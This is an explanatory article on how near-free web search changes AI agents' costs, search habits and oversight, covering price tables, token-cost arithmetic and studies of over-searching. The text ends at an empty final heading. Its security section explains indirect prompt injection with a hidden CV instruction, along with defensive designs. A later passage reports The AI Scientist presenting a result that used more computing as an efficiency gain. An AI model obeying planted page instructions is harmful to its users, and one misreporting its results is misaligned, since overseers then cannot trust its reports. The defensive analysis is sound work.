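# How near-free web search changes what AI agents do and how they can be overseen

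## How an agent searches the web and what a search costs

An AI agent is a language model that chooses and carries out a series of actions towards a goal, such as answering a research question or repairing a program. To search the web, the model writes a query, a search service returns a list of results, and the model reads them before its next step. Search lets the model find information about events after its training and cite sources for what it writes. Developers usually pay for each query, and by late 2026 the cheapest sellers charged a small fraction of a cent.

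An agent whose searches cost almost nothing might look up things it already knows, prefer whatever it finds to what it learned in training, or read more pages written to mislead it. A person checking its work might have hundreds of lookups to review. Whether any of this happens depends partly on how the search loop works and on the full cost of a search, which is often much higher than the fee.

### One question through the loop

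Anthropic's *Web search tool*, the documentation for the search function of the company's Claude models, has a worked example in which someone asks when Claude Shannon, the founder of information theory, was born.

The agent first decides whether to search or to answer from what it learned in training. According to Anthropic, Claude searches when a request depends on something current or changeable, such as a share price or a company's latest product, and when the user asks for a lookup. It answers directly on established facts, mathematics and creative writing. The model searches in the sample exchange, although a birth date from 1916 is an established fact and by these criteria it should search only if the user asked it to.

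Next the model writes its query, "claude shannon birth date". The harness, the software and standing instructions that define the model's tools and run its calls, sends the query to the search service. This request counts as one search call, however many pages the service opens. *Look It Up* (Kale, 2026), a test of the built-in search of four OpenAI and Anthropic models, counts calls the same way.

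The search returns a list of results. In Claude's version, each result includes a web address, a title, the page's age and some of its content. The number of results varies by seller. The Chinese AI company DeepSeek returns ten unless the developer asks for another number, up to fifty, according to Rijo (2026), in *DeepSeek prices web search for AI agents at $0.75 per 1,000 calls*.

The harness puts the results into the model's context, which is all the text the model can read when it produces its next step. Models read and write in tokens, units of about three quarters of an English word, and model providers bill by the token. Anthropic's basic search tool puts every result into the context, relevant or not. With a newer version, Claude writes and runs a short program that filters the results first, so only the relevant part goes in.

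If the results only hint at the answer, the agent can fetch a page, which means requesting the text at a specific web address. Anthropic's *Pricing* puts an average web page at about 2,500 tokens, a large page of technical documentation at 25,000 and a research paper in PDF at 125,000. After reading the page, the model decides again whether to try a better query, fetch something else or answer.

The model answers the Shannon question with one search, giving the date with a link to Wikipedia and a short excerpt from the page. The sample response lists 931 output tokens and 6,039 input tokens, the equivalent of about 4,500 words of reading for a one-line question. Anthropic expects one to three searches for a single fact, and ten or more for comparisons or for research on several companies or people. A developer can set a call budget, which limits the number or total cost of an agent's calls.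 In Anthropic's tool, the budget is a maximum number of searches per turn. Failed searches count towards it, even though the company does not charge for them.

### What the sellers charge

All the fees below except DeepSeek's come from price lists that the sellers published in October and November 2026: Ceramic's *Pricing*, Brave's *Getting started* and the developer pages of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. Rijo took DeepSeek's fee from the company's announcement and documentation.

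| Seller | Fee per 1,000 searches | Date | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ceramic | $0.25 | 22 November | $0.20 on a plan costing $99 a month |
| DeepSeek, from Rijo | $0.75 | 17 October | Fetches cost another $0.75 per 1,000 |
| Brave | $5 | 27 November | $5 of free credit each month |
| OpenAI | $10 | 23 November | Tokens in the results cost extra |
| Anthropic | $10 | 13 November | Tokens in the results cost extra; fetches carry no fee |
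| Google | $14 | 11 October | First 5,000 searches a month free |

Ceramic, founded by the former Google search architect Anna Patterson, still listed a price of $0.05 per 1,000 queries in its *FAQs* in late August 2026. Its newer November price list gives $0.25. Estimates of how far search prices have fallen therefore depend on which figure is used. For a developer who switches from a tool that charges $10 per 1,000 queries, the price falls 40-fold at the November rate, compared with 200-fold at the August rate.

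The sellers also count searches differently. Google charges for every query its model sends, and one user request can trigger several. Anthropic counts each search once, regardless of how many results it returns. Because an agent may need anywhere from one search to thirty for an answer, the price per 1,000 searches is a poor guide to the price of 1,000 answers.

Switching between some of these sellers takes little work. In October 2026 the internet infrastructure company Cloudflare began reselling searches from Ceramic, Exa and Linkup at their list prices. In the examples in Cloudflare's *Introducing Web Search API* (2026), the developer picks the seller by changing one word in the request.

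### What reading adds

The search fee covers only the results, so the developer also pays for the model to read them. That charge recurs at every later step because the harness resends the whole context to the model. With prompt caching, model providers store a processed copy of text the model has already read and charge a fraction of the normal price when the harness sends it again.

Suppose an agent makes *n* searches, one per step, and each returns *r* tokens. The model reads *n* × *r* tokens for the first time. It re-reads the first search's results *n* − 1 times, the second's *n* − 2 times, and so on, for a total of *r* × *n*(*n* − 1)/2 re-read tokens.

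Take 40 searches that return 3,000 tokens each, an assumed input price of $3 per million tokens, and re-reading at a tenth of that:

- First reading: 120,000 tokens at $3 per million, or $0.36.
- Re-reading: 780 × 3,000 = 2.34 million tokens at $0.30 per million, or $0.70.
- Reading in all: about $1.06.

At $10 per 1,000 calls, the 40 searches cost $0.40 in fees, which brings the total to $1.46. At Ceramic's August price of $0.05 per 1,000 calls, the fees are $0.002 and the total is $1.06, so a 200-fold drop in the fee lowers the total by about 27%.

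Re-reading also makes each search more expensive than the last, even if the search service charges nothing. In this example, the first search adds just under a cent to the cost of reading at the next step. After the fortieth, the model reads 3,000 new tokens and re-reads 117,000 old ones, which costs 4.4 cents before any fee. Doubling the run to 80 searches doubles the fees but more than triples the cost of reading, to $3.56.

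Using actual prices changes the result a great deal. For Claude Sonnet 5.5, a mid-range model, Anthropic charges $2 per million input tokens, $2.50 per million if it also stores the text for reuse, and $0.10 per million each time the model re-reads stored text. The same 40 searches then cost $0.30 for first reading and $0.23 for re-reading. Adding search fees of $10 per 1,000 searches brings the total to $0.93. At Ceramic's current fee of $0.25 per 1,000, the total is $0.54, a saving of 42%. The table repeats the calculation for other models at Anthropic's and OpenAI's standard rates.

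| Model | Input price per million tokens | Reading | Total, fee at $10 | Total, fee at $0.25 | Saving |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | $10 | $3.84 | $4.24 | $3.85 | 9% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $1.67 | $2.07 | $1.68 | 19% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 | $1.07 | $1.47 | $1.08 | 27% |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | $2 | $0.53 | $0.93 | $0.54 | 42% |
| GPT-6 Luna | $0.10 | $0.04 | $0.44 | $0.05 | 89% |

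The fall in search fees barely changes the bill for a developer running OpenAI's most expensive model on this list. With Luna, the cheapest, the fee was about nine tenths of the bill, so cheap search cuts the cost of the same work to a ninth. If near-free search changes how much developers let their agents search, the change should appear first with small models.

These totals leave out the cost of the model's own writing, its standing instructions and any pages it fetches, all of which shrink the search fee's share. Reading one 125,000-token research paper once costs $0.25 at Sonnet's basic rate, the same as 1,000 Ceramic queries. The totals also leave out two savings that raise the fee's share: filtering, which puts fewer tokens in the context, and sending several queries in one step, which means fewer rounds of re-reading. Caching matters most, because without it the reading for the 40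 searches would cost $4.92 on Sonnet 5.5, roughly nine times as much.

Ceramic's *The Web Search API Built for LLMs* uses the slogan "Search costs more than intelligence" and sets search at $14 per 1,000 queries against $2 for the model, xAI's Grok 4.6. But the $2 covers only the roughly 300 tokens the model writes in each answer, not the results it reads. At $2 per million input tokens, reading 3,000 tokens of results for each of the 1,000 queries adds $6. Search still costs more than the model's $8 total, so the slogan holds for single lookups with a model at that price. It is wrong for long runs on the larger models, where reading costs more than search even at the highest fee in the price list.

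The same sales page includes an example in which Ceramic's cheaper searches could make an answer more expensive. For a question about weight-loss drugs, it shows a competitor's tool making three searches at $14 per 1,000 and Ceramic's making twelve at $0.25 per 1,000. Search fees fall from 4.2 cents to 0.3 cents. But if each search returns 3,000 tokens and the model reads them at $2 per million, the cost of reading the results once rises from 1.8 cents to 7.2 cents. That brings the total from 6 cents to 7.5 cents, before any re-reading. Ceramic's sample answer is more detailed and may well be worth the extra cent and a half.

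### Three prices that "near-free" can mean

The developer pays the prices described above. In the basic loop, the model receives search results but no information about the charge, so the price can affect its behavior only through limits and instructions that the developer adds.

A second price is the one the agent is told, which need not match any real charge. *EcoAgent-Bench* (Wu, Gong and colleagues, 2026) is a set of 304 test tasks in which every action has a stated price and every task has a budget. A keyword search of local documents costs 18 units, reading a document 22, a broader web search 70, a call to a deep-research agent 260 and a call to a human 520. Wu and colleagues took the rough ordering from public prices but warn against reading these abstract units as dollars. Even if web search became free, an agent in this test would still be charged 70 units for it. In one task, about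 who introduced a fourteenth-century system of musical notation, the budget is 90 and a local document contains the answer, so the agent can afford a local search and one reading but not deep research. In another, the budget is 480 and only deep research finds the answer. Experiments are needed to show whether agents adjust to the prices they see.

The price an agent is told most closely matches the price paid in a payment scheme that Brave (2026) added to its search service on 12 November. The scheme lets an agent buy searches one at a time, without an account or access key. The agent first sends its query without paying. Brave's server replies with the standard web status code "402 Payment Required", the search's price and payment details. The agent then signs a payment in USDC, a digital currency pegged to the US dollar, and resends the query with the payment attached. Brave verifies the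 payment, runs the search and returns the results with a receipt for the transaction, which is recorded on a public blockchain called Base. Each search costs half a cent, the same as Brave's ordinary rate.

Here a real price reaches the agent's side on every call, and somebody has to put money in the agent's wallet before it can search. The model may still not see the price. Wallet software can read the payment demand, sign and retry by itself, so that the price never enters the model's context, just as with a monthly invoice. A developer who wants the agent to weigh the cost of each search has to pass the price to the model.

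The third price is the penalty for searching during training. Developers train agents partly by reinforcement learning, in which the model attempts many tasks, a program scores the attempts, and training makes the high-scoring behaviour more likely. The score can include a penalty for effort. Wu and colleagues use such a score to define how an economical agent would behave in their tests. A correct answer within budget earns *R* − λ*C*, where *R* is the reward for being right, *C* is the total cost of the actions and λ sets how heavily cost counts. A wrong answer within budget earns −λ*C*, and going over budget earns negative infinity. They use the formula to judge behaviour, but a developer could train on a similar score. A model trained with λ at zero has no reason to stop searching as long as another search might help, however much the searches cost the developer, while a model trained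 with a high λ learns to guess early.

A seller can cut its search fee from $10 to $0.25 overnight, but the agent's prompt and its habits from training stay the same until a developer rewrites the prompt or retrains the model.

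## Four views of what near-free search does

Developers and researchers disagree about how those prompts and habits should change once search is almost free. Sellers of cheap search, and some of their customers, would let agents search without limit. Others want to restrict searching because models are poor judges of when they need to search. Security researchers worry mostly about the text that searches bring in. Some critics of automated research care more about tying each claim in the answer to a source than about the number of searches. Only the sellers base their argument on price, so applying the other three views to near-free search involves some inference.

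### Scarce search makes agents guess

Ceramic makes the most direct case for searching freely in its blog post *Why Web Search Is Now the Dominant Cost in Your AI Project* (2026). The company estimates that training data ends six to nine months before a model's release, so even a new model has no information about recent events unless it searches. Developers who pay for every search ration it. They cap the number per session, keep search for premium users, skip it on questions that seem unimportant and leave it out of products built on small, cheap models. The model then has to answer from memory. If price is the reason for rationing, near-free search lets developers search on every question and verify every answer before a user sees it.

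Patterson (2026), in *Why AI Agents Need Their Own Search Infrastructure*, adds that a person types one query and reads the results, while an agent may send fifty for a single task as it verifies a fact, follows it up and compares sources. Platforms often cap those searches to save money, even when they have the technical capacity for more. TBPN Digest's *Ceramic AI wants to slash web search costs* (2026), a summary of an interview with Patterson, describes the company's proposal for what it calls supervised generation, in which a model would keep checking its text against live search results as it writes.

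Ceramic earns money from each search, so its enthusiasm is weak evidence. But some people who don't sell search agree, including the programmer and blogger Simon Willison. In *GPT-5 Thinking in ChatGPT (aka Research Goblin) is shockingly good at search*, Willison (2025) praises OpenAI's GPT-5 for doing an "often unreasonable amount of work" to find an answer. When he asked for the official name of the University of Cambridge, the model already had the right answer but spent 19 seconds confirming it online. Willison welcomed the extra work because it produced a citation.

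Academics made a related case before agents were common. *Reliable, Adaptable, and Attributable Language Models with Retrieval* (2024), a position paper, argues for building models around looking things up because they would be more reliable and easier to adapt, and their answers would be easier to trace to sources. The paper concedes that such models may still make things up.

The premise about guessing doesn't depend on anyone's prices. *Before Agents Decide* (2026) illustrates it with a Rubik's Cube behind an interface that shows an agent only one face. The agent can't work out the other five faces by reasoning about that one, but it can still produce a polished answer without ever turning the cube. The paper's recommendation is more modest than Ceramic's. It says an agent should judge whether it has enough evidence before it answers, which won't always mean another search. Several research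 teams think agents can't make that judgement.

### Agents misjudge when to search

*Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models* (Xie, Gopinath and colleagues at Apple and Duke University, 2026) defines over-searching as continuing to search after further calls have stopped improving the answer. The problem is clearest with questions that have no definite answer. Nobody knows who will be president of the United States in 2075, a question about tigers' eggs wrongly assumes that tigers lay them, and "What is the capital of Georgia?" could refer to the country or the US state. The right response to each is abstention, which means declining to give a definite answer to the question as put. Searching adds cost and may also return pages that look relevant enough to lead the model to answer anyway.

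Xie and colleagues offer two reasons why agents don't stop. Reinforcement learning often rewards only the final answer, so models learn to work longer without learning when the extra work is pointless. The web also seldom records what nobody knows, so an agent with an unanswerable question rarely finds a page confirming that no answer exists, and it may carry on as if it hadn't searched enough. Better prompts helped in the team's tests but didn't solve the problem, so they suggest that developers may have to train models to stop when more searching is pointless.

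Wu, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *To Call or Not to Call*, come from the Max Planck Institute for Software Systems and are a different team from the one behind EcoAgent-Bench. They divide the decision to use a tool into three parts:

- Need: the model's unaided answer would fall short of an acceptable standard.
- Utility: Δ, the model's score with the tool minus its score without it.
- Affordability: the gain is worth the cost of the call.

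If *c* is the cost of a search in the same units as the score, an agent should search only when Δ > *c*. Near-free search lowers *c*, so more searches meet this condition. But even at *c* = 0, the rule excludes every search that leaves the answer unchanged or makes it worse. If a model would answer perfectly from memory, searching can't improve its score and could lower it.

The agent has to decide whether to search before it knows Δ. Need depends only on the model and the question, but utility also depends on what the search service returns and how well the model uses it. Wu, Lee and colleagues conclude that models are unreliable judges of both. Models make calls they don't need and skip calls that would help, so the team wants outside guidance on which calls to make. *When Does Correction Become Repair?* (2026) labels needless calls "over-delegation" and answering without the necessary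 evidence "tool bypass".

This argument can also support searching freely. If an agent can't tell helpful searches from harmful ones, and the average search does more good than harm, a developer may do better to make it search every time than to let it choose. Searching selectively is better only if a person or another program can identify the harmful searches in advance.

Some evidence suggests that this is possible. *LLM Agents Already Know When to Call Tools* (2026) describes a simple classifier that reads a model's internal state just before it responds and predicts whether it needs a tool. Wu, Lee and colleagues found that internal states usually predicted need better than the model's own statements did, but they had much less success predicting utility. So it is probably too strong to say that agents cannot judge when they need a tool. Models have part of the information but often fail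 to act on it, a mismatch that *Model-Adaptive Tool Necessity Reveals the Knowing-Doing Gap in LLM Tool Use* (2026) calls the "knowing-doing gap".

### Every page is untrusted input

Security researchers start from how a model processes text. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, a December 2025 article for the UK's National Cyber Security Centre, David C explains that a model receives its instructions and any outside material as one sequence of text. It then predicts what comes next, with no firm boundary between instructions and data. A job applicant could therefore hide a sentence in a CV telling the model to approve it for interview. In this kind of attack, called indirect prompt injection, someone plants instructions in a page or document so that an agent reading it follows them instead of its user's instructions.

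Databases had a similar weakness, and programmers fixed it by sending commands and data separately. David C thinks language models may never get an equivalent fix. Filters can block known phrases, but an attacker can reword an instruction in endless ways. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a review of the field, says that labelling outside text and training models to favour trusted instructions both reduce the risk but don't remove it.

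The remaining option is to limit what the agent can do, using ordinary software that the model can't override. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues, 2025) proposes a strict rule that once an agent has read untrusted text, that text must be unable to trigger any consequential action. In one design, the agent commits to a plan before it reads anything. If it is told to send today's schedule to the boss, it plans to read the calendar and then email one fixed address. A malicious calendar entry can still change the email's contents, but not its recipient. Another design gives each document to a separate model that has no tools and may return only a yes or no.

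Willison enjoys how much GPT-5 searches, but in *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (2025) he warns users never to combine private data, untrusted content and a way of sending information out. Web pages are untrusted content, and fetching one can send information out because the requested address can contain stolen text. Giving a browsing agent access to its user's email may therefore combine all three.

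Other researchers try to control what the agent reads. *Untrusted Content Masking for Web Agents with Security Guarantees* (2026) describes software that replaces comments, reviews and advertisements with labelled placeholders before the agent sees the page. In *Prismata*, Villa and Tan (2026) both hide content and limit the agent's actions.

Masking assumes that part of the page is safe. *Securing Web Agents with the Compile-Then-Execute Paradigm* (2026) states a similar assumption for its own defence, which trusts the website's operator but not the site's commenters, advertisers or outside sellers. That suits an agent shopping at a known store, but an agent searching the open web can land on an attacker's site, where no part of the page is safe. Limits on the agent's actions still help there, but they don't protect its answer. If the agent's only job is to write a report, changing what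 the report says may be all the attacker wants.

### A source for every claim

*From Fluent to Verifiable* (Rasheed, Banerjee and colleagues, 2026) is about agents that write research reports. An agent can produce a report in minutes, but a careful reader must still work out which passage supports which sentence. As reports become easier to produce, checking them becomes the bottleneck.

The most worrying errors are hard to spot, such as citing a real paper that is on the right topic but doesn't support the claim. Rasheed and colleagues blame this partly on retrieval systems that match texts by similarity. Two studies that disagree about whether a treatment works can both rank highly for the same query because they mention the same treatment and symptoms. More searching by this method finds more pages on the topic, but not necessarily more support for the claim.

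They think ordinary logs don't solve the problem either. They describe a system called The AI Scientist that tried to reduce the computing needed for training. Its experiment used more computing, but its report presented the result as improved efficiency. The logs showed what the system had run but not how it had reached that conclusion, and outside evaluators spent hours working that out.

Rasheed and colleagues therefore want each claim linked to specific passages, with a record of whether each passage supports or contradicts it, and they propose a standard for measuring how well agents do this. Checking a claim should take far less effort than producing it. Fifty searches recorded this way could make a report easier to trust, while a plain log of them would mostly give the reader more to go through.

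One objection is that better models will make this unnecessary. Rasheed and colleagues reply that readers of a correct report still need to know which source supports which claim. Another objection is that constant checking is too slow and expensive, to which they reply that catching an error early is cheaper than cleaning up after it. That is convincing for a scientific paper that others will build on, but less so for a question like whether Starbucks sells cake pops in Britain, which Willison also asked.

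*From Evidence to Action* (2026) points out that even a good record can show only what information an agent had and what the agent did, not what the model internally relied on. A reader can still check whether a claim is true by seeing whether the passage supports it, but it is harder for an investigator to find out whether a planted page changed the answer, because that depends on what the model relied on.

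### Which views can be combined

An agent can search freely and still be strictly controlled. Willison likes agents that search a lot, but he is glad that this one can't send email, and he always opens its search record to judge the answer. The design with separate readers also suits heavy searching, because an agent could send fifty pages to fifty isolated models and a hostile page would affect only its own reader's verdict. The developer would pay for fifty extra model calls, which could easily cost more than the searches.

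Control and traceability are harder to combine. If the isolated model that reads web pages may return only yes or no, the final answer has no source text to quote. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe a possible solution, in which the isolated model stores text under a label and the planning model handles the label without seeing the text. Ordinary software could then attach the stored passage to the finished answer. The two camps also want some of the same records. David C recommends logging enough to spot an attack, possibly including the model's full inputs and outputs and its tool calls. Rasheed and colleagues would need those records too, though they wouldn't consider them sufficient.

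The sharpest conflict is between searching on every question and searching only when necessary, but the Cambridge example suggests that even these two sides are partly measuring different things. The search didn't change a correct answer, so it was over-searching by Xie and colleagues' definition. But it gave Willison a citation, which earns no credit in a score based only on correctness.

### Where the views part

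Five disagreements remain, and evidence can help with all of them.

1. Are many calls wasted? Ceramic presents extra searches as extra angles and fresher facts. Xie and colleagues and the Max Planck team expect many of them to add nothing or do harm. The answer depends partly on whether a citation for something the model already knew counts as a benefit.

2. Does price matter? Ceramic thinks that price is what holds agents back. Xie and colleagues trace over-searching to training and to the web itself, neither of which changes when a seller cuts its fee. Their cost formula also counts the tokens a model reads, so a free call still has a cost. *SMART* (2025) comes closer to blaming cheap search, suggesting that agents overuse tools partly because looking things up seems easier than reasoning. But ease and price are different things.

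3. Do agents defer to what they read, and is that bad? For Ceramic, live results correct a model's outdated memory. *A Technique of Pure Reason*, a forum post, goes further and predicts models that store less knowledge, reason better and get the rest from tools. Such a model would have to rely on its sources. Xie and colleagues worry about the cases where the model was right to abstain and misleading pages persuade it to answer.

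4. Does risk grow with reading? Each new page is another chance to meet planted instructions, which counts against searching freely. Supporters can reply that extra sources may also expose a false one. Security researchers who favour isolation would say that the number of pages matters less than what a hostile page can make the agent do.

5. Can anyone check the retrieval trail, meaning the record of an agent's queries, the results, the pages it read and how it used them? Willison finds it useful to read the trail of a short search. Rasheed and colleagues doubt that this works for long reports unless the agent links claims to evidence as it writes. Those links help only if they are accurate, and checking them has to take much less time than doing the research again.

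## Do agents search more than they need to?

Most messages to chatbots don't lead to a web search. *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents* (Amani, Lee and colleagues, 2026) analyses 171,264 conversations donated by 613 people, who used their right under European data protection law to obtain their chat histories from ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or DeepSeek. Of the 844,968 turns, each a user's message and the model's reply, 48,703 (5.8%) involved a web search. The share was 6.1% for ChatGPT, 5.6% for Grok, 4.8% for DeepSeek and 2.6% for Claude.

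These averages probably understate current use. ChatGPT's tool use in the data goes back to 2023, while Grok's searches begin only in early 2026. The monthly share of turns with a search has risen on all four platforms, most sharply on Grok and DeepSeek since the start of 2026. It has also risen across most topics, though questions about travel trigger far more searches than questions about health. Reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, search more often than other models, so part of the rise may come from users moving to newer models. The histories don't include what the companies pay for search, so they can't show whether cheaper search contributed to the rise.

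When a chatbot searches, it usually sends more than one query. Claude averaged 1.8 per prompt, ChatGPT 3.1 and Grok 4.6. ChatGPT's queries returned about 43 links per prompt, and its answers cited only about 13% of them. But Amani and colleagues found that pages the answers never cited supported a sizeable share of the answers' claims, so counting queries or uncited links can't show whether a search was worth making. That requires comparing the answer with the one the model would have given without searching.

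### The same 1,000 prompts with and without search

Amani and colleagues made that comparison with four models and 1,000 opening messages from ChatGPT users, chosen so that half had originally led to a search. Questions worth searching are therefore much more common in the sample than in ordinary chat. OpenAI's GPT-5.3-chat searched on 140 of the messages and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 on 825. Tests on OpenAI's models suggest that both the standing instructions and the model itself contribute to such differences. The models' built-in knowledge also differs, but probably not enough to justify a sixfold gap, so GPT skipped useful searches, Claude made useless ones, or both.

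The team then reran the prompts on which each model had chosen to search, with search switched off. Another model graded all the answers from 1 to 5.

| Model | Prompts searched | Factuality without search | Factuality with search | Completeness without search | Completeness with search |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-chat | 140 | 2.81 | 3.50 | 2.56 | 3.52 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 584 | 2.50 | 3.13 | 2.91 | 3.50 |
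| Grok 4.3 | 766 | 3.30 | 3.81 | 3.57 | 4.13 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 825 | 3.41 | 3.29 | 3.30 | 3.47 |

Searching made Claude's answers a little more complete and a little less accurate. The other three models improved on both measures.

Grok searched almost as often as Claude and still gained an average of half a point of factuality. Frequent searching can therefore help, even though the top and bottom rows alone might suggest that agents do better when they search sparingly. Multiplying the average gain by the number of prompts on which each model searched gives Grok a total gain of about 391 points, against 97 for GPT. GPT may have passed up many useful searches, but nobody tested this by forcing it to search on the other 860 prompts.

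GPT's answers to the 860 prompts where it didn't search scored 3.97 for factuality, well above the 3.50 for prompts where it did. All four models show this pattern, and Amani and colleagues take it as a sign that models are quite good at judging when they can do without a search. They may be right, but easy questions get high scores anyway, and without a forced search there is no way to tell whether searching would have improved the answers.

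Claude's loss of accuracy is also small compared with the uncertainty in the grading. In a check of 30 answers, the grading model's factuality score was within one point of the human verdict only 67% of the time, and the human graders agreed with each other on factuality barely more than by chance. The grading model's prompt included the question and the answer but no search results, so if it relied on its training data, it could have marked down correct facts that were more recent than that data. The result is therefore weak evidence that searching harmed Claude. It is better evidence that searching helped Claude little on 825 prompts, because the same grading model found clear gains for the other three models.

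### Three runs of every question

Wu, Lee and colleagues ran a more complete test. Each model answered every question first without search, then with a required search, and then free to choose whether to search. Seven of the paper's eight authors also worked on the Amani study, so the two studies aren't fully independent.

The first two runs measure need and Δ, the gain from searching. On open-ended questions, a model counts as needing help if it scores below about 0.9 without search. Scores range from 0 to 1, so a model that scores 0.85 without search needs help but can gain at most 0.15. The third run shows whether the model chose to search on the questions where Δ was positive.

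In the main test, models wrote a paragraph about each of 500 names taken from real chats. Software split each paragraph into claims and checked them on the web. The score was the share of correct claims.

"Sky Blue" shows how a search can lower that score. Without search, OpenAI's open-weight model GPT-OSS-120B described the colour and got every claim right, partly because there is little to get wrong about a colour. When forced to search, it found pages about Coventry City, an English football club nicknamed the Sky Blues, and wrote about the club instead. It made mistakes about the club's history and stadium, and scored 0.58.

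That model's answers fell short on 350 of the 500 names, and forcing it to search improved 44% of those answers. Its unaided answers on the other 150 were already good, and searching made 32% of them worse. Because these gains and losses offset each other, the average effect of searching can look small even when the effect on individual questions is large.

OpenAI's GPT-5.5 is the clearest case. It scored 0.85 without search, 0.86 with forced search and 0.85 when it chose for itself. Taking the better of the no-search and forced-search answers for each name would have scored 0.94. GPT-5.5 searched on 32% of the names, while the ideal policy would have searched on 39%, so it lost accuracy by searching on the wrong names rather than by searching too often. The pattern was much the same on 500 questions from real users, where GPT-5.5 again searched on 32% and the ideal was 40%.

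The 0.94 is too high a target, though. GPT-5.5's answers vary from run to run, so picking the better of two would raise the score even if searching did nothing. Wu, Lee and colleagues call it an upper bound, since no real agent can see both answers before deciding.

The results on 314 short factual questions look worse for search. Forcing GPT-5.5 to search cut its accuracy from 0.65 to 0.57. When it could choose, the model searched on 49% of the questions, but a forced search corrected a wrong answer on only 11%. Taken at face value, these figures imply that more than three quarters of the searches it chose to make didn't correct a wrong answer.

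There is reason to doubt this result. Llama 3.2, a model with only 3 billion parameters, scored 0.65 on the same questions when forced to use search. A frontier model should be able to use search results at least as well as a small one, so something in the set-up, perhaps the 512-token limit on answers, may have lowered GPT-5.5's score.

The study also let a model search only once. The search returned up to five results, each with a title, a short snippet and a web address, and the model couldn't open the pages. The test of names showed a similar pattern with results from Perplexity, Brave and Tavily, so Google's results weren't the cause. But the study measures the value of seeing one set of search results, which is a poor guide to the value of search for an agent that reads the pages and searches again.

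### The price of one more right answer

Xie and colleagues did let models search repeatedly. They wrote 1,188 questions, half answerable and half not, matched for topic and length. For example, "How many eggs do tigers lay?" is paired with "How many cubs does a tiger give birth to?" A model earns credit for abstaining on the first and answering the second correctly. In most of the tests, models could search a stored copy of Wikipedia up to ten times.

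To compare benefit with cost, the team counts tokens per correct answer, where a correct abstention also counts as correct. The cost of one question is

*g* + 0.25*x* + 500*n*

where *g* is the number of tokens the model writes, *x* the number it reads and *n* the number of searches. Reading a token costs a quarter as much as writing one, and a search costs as much as writing 500. Dividing the total cost of all the questions by the number of correct responses gives the measure.

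Suppose a model's costs are 1 unit for each token it writes, a quarter of a unit for each token it reads, and 500 units for each search. If it answers 100 questions without searching, reading 100 tokens and writing 200 for each, it costs 225 units per question, or 22,500 in all. If 55 answers are correct, each correct answer costs about 409 units. If the model instead searches once per question and reads 1,700 tokens, it costs 1,125 units per question, or 112,500 in all. If 58 answers are then correct, each correct answer costs about 1,940 units.

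Even that average understates how much searching used for each answer it corrected. Searching used an extra 90,000 units and produced only three more correct responses, or 30,000 units for each. This cost per corrected answer, the extra cost of searching divided by the net gain in correct responses, is more useful for deciding whether to search, because the average includes all the questions the model would have got right anyway.

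The 500 in the formula appears to come from an arithmetic slip. Xie and colleagues base it on a fee of $5 per 1,000 searches and on the prices of GPT-4o-mini, an older OpenAI model that cost $0.60 per million tokens written. At those prices, one search costs as much as writing about 8,300 tokens. A weight of 500 corresponds to a fee of $0.30 per 1,000 searches, close to the $0.25 that Ceramic charged in November 2026, so the study accidentally treats search as nearly free. Even at that weight, turning search on doubled the average cost per correct response across the study's nine models, from 382 units to 765.

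The team also raised the search limit for OpenAI's o4-mini in steps from 0 to 19. The last column below is the cost per correct response multiplied by the share of correct responses.

| Searches allowed | Correct responses | Cost per correct response | Cost per question |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 57.40% | 722 | 414 |
| 1 | 59.85% | 3,527 | 2,111 |
| 3 | 60.85% | 4,661 | 2,836 |
| 7 | 60.70% | 6,510 | 3,951 |
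| 19 | 60.05% | 9,120 | 5,477 |

Allowing one search added about 1,700 units per question and made another 2.45% of responses correct. That is roughly 69,000 units per corrected answer, or about 4 cents at GPT-4o-mini's price. Raising the limit from one search to three corrected more answers at a similar cost per answer. Raising it from three to 19 nearly doubled the cost per question and lowered accuracy by 0.8 percentage points.

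The shape of this curve is more reliable than the 4-cent figure. In the study's main comparison, o4-mini averaged about 1,020 units per correct response with a limit of ten searches, compared with about 7,500 in this series with a limit of nine. The two figures are hard to reconcile. In both sets of results, though, search raises accuracy on answerable questions and makes each correct response more expensive.

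Another of the team's tests measures wasted searches directly. For each question a model got right, the researchers made it answer again using only the first few of its searches, to find the smallest number that would have been enough. Six models averaged 0.62 searches per question but needed only 0.36. Xie and colleagues describe this as 70% over-searching. The excess is about a quarter of a search per question, which costs about a quarter of a cent even at $10 per 1,000 searches. But the test leaves out questions the model got wrong, and those may be where the long, fruitless searches are.

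### Searching for answers that don't exist

The strongest evidence against free searching comes from unanswerable questions. With search on, the nine models' average accuracy on answerable questions rose from 55.5% to 68.8%, but their average rate of correctly abstaining on unanswerable ones fell from 54.7% to 47.7%. In the series with o4-mini, the abstention rate fell from 52.3% with no search to 46.3% with a limit of 19 searches.

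Hermes 3, a model with 3 billion parameters, accounts for much of the average drop in correct abstentions. It abstained correctly on 60.8% of unanswerable questions without search but only 27.5% with it. Among the other eight models, the average fell from 52.7% to 50.2%, and one of them, Kimi K2, improved slightly. Their accuracy on answerable questions rose by more than 12 percentage points. For most of the models tested, search therefore helped much more on answerable questions than it hurt on unanswerable ones.

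How much the harm matters depends on how often people ask unanswerable questions. The test gives answerable and unanswerable questions equal weight, and Xie and colleagues took the unanswerable ones from existing test sets, not from the logs of a real search service. If one question in twenty has no answer, a small loss of abstention barely reduces the overall gain. The loss matters more for a medical chatbot whose users often leave out crucial details. Even without search, the models abstained on only 28% of questions with missing details, and with search they abstained on 22%.

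For most models, costs were highest when they tried to answer a question that had no answer, because they kept searching. Bad results also led to more searching. Replacing Wikipedia with a noisy collection of ordinary web pages raised the cost per correct response to 3.6 times its previous level. Searching again makes sense after a badly worded query, but it can't reveal who will win the 2030 World Cup.

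GPT-4o-mini dates from 2024 and o4-mini from 2025, so the percentages aren't a reliable guide to how models on sale in late 2026 behave. But the study gives little reason to expect that more reasoning alone will fix the problem. Raising o4-mini's reasoning effort from low to high nearly tripled the cost per correct response, while accuracy on answerable questions rose by half a percentage point and correct abstention fell by 1.2 points.

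### When searching pays

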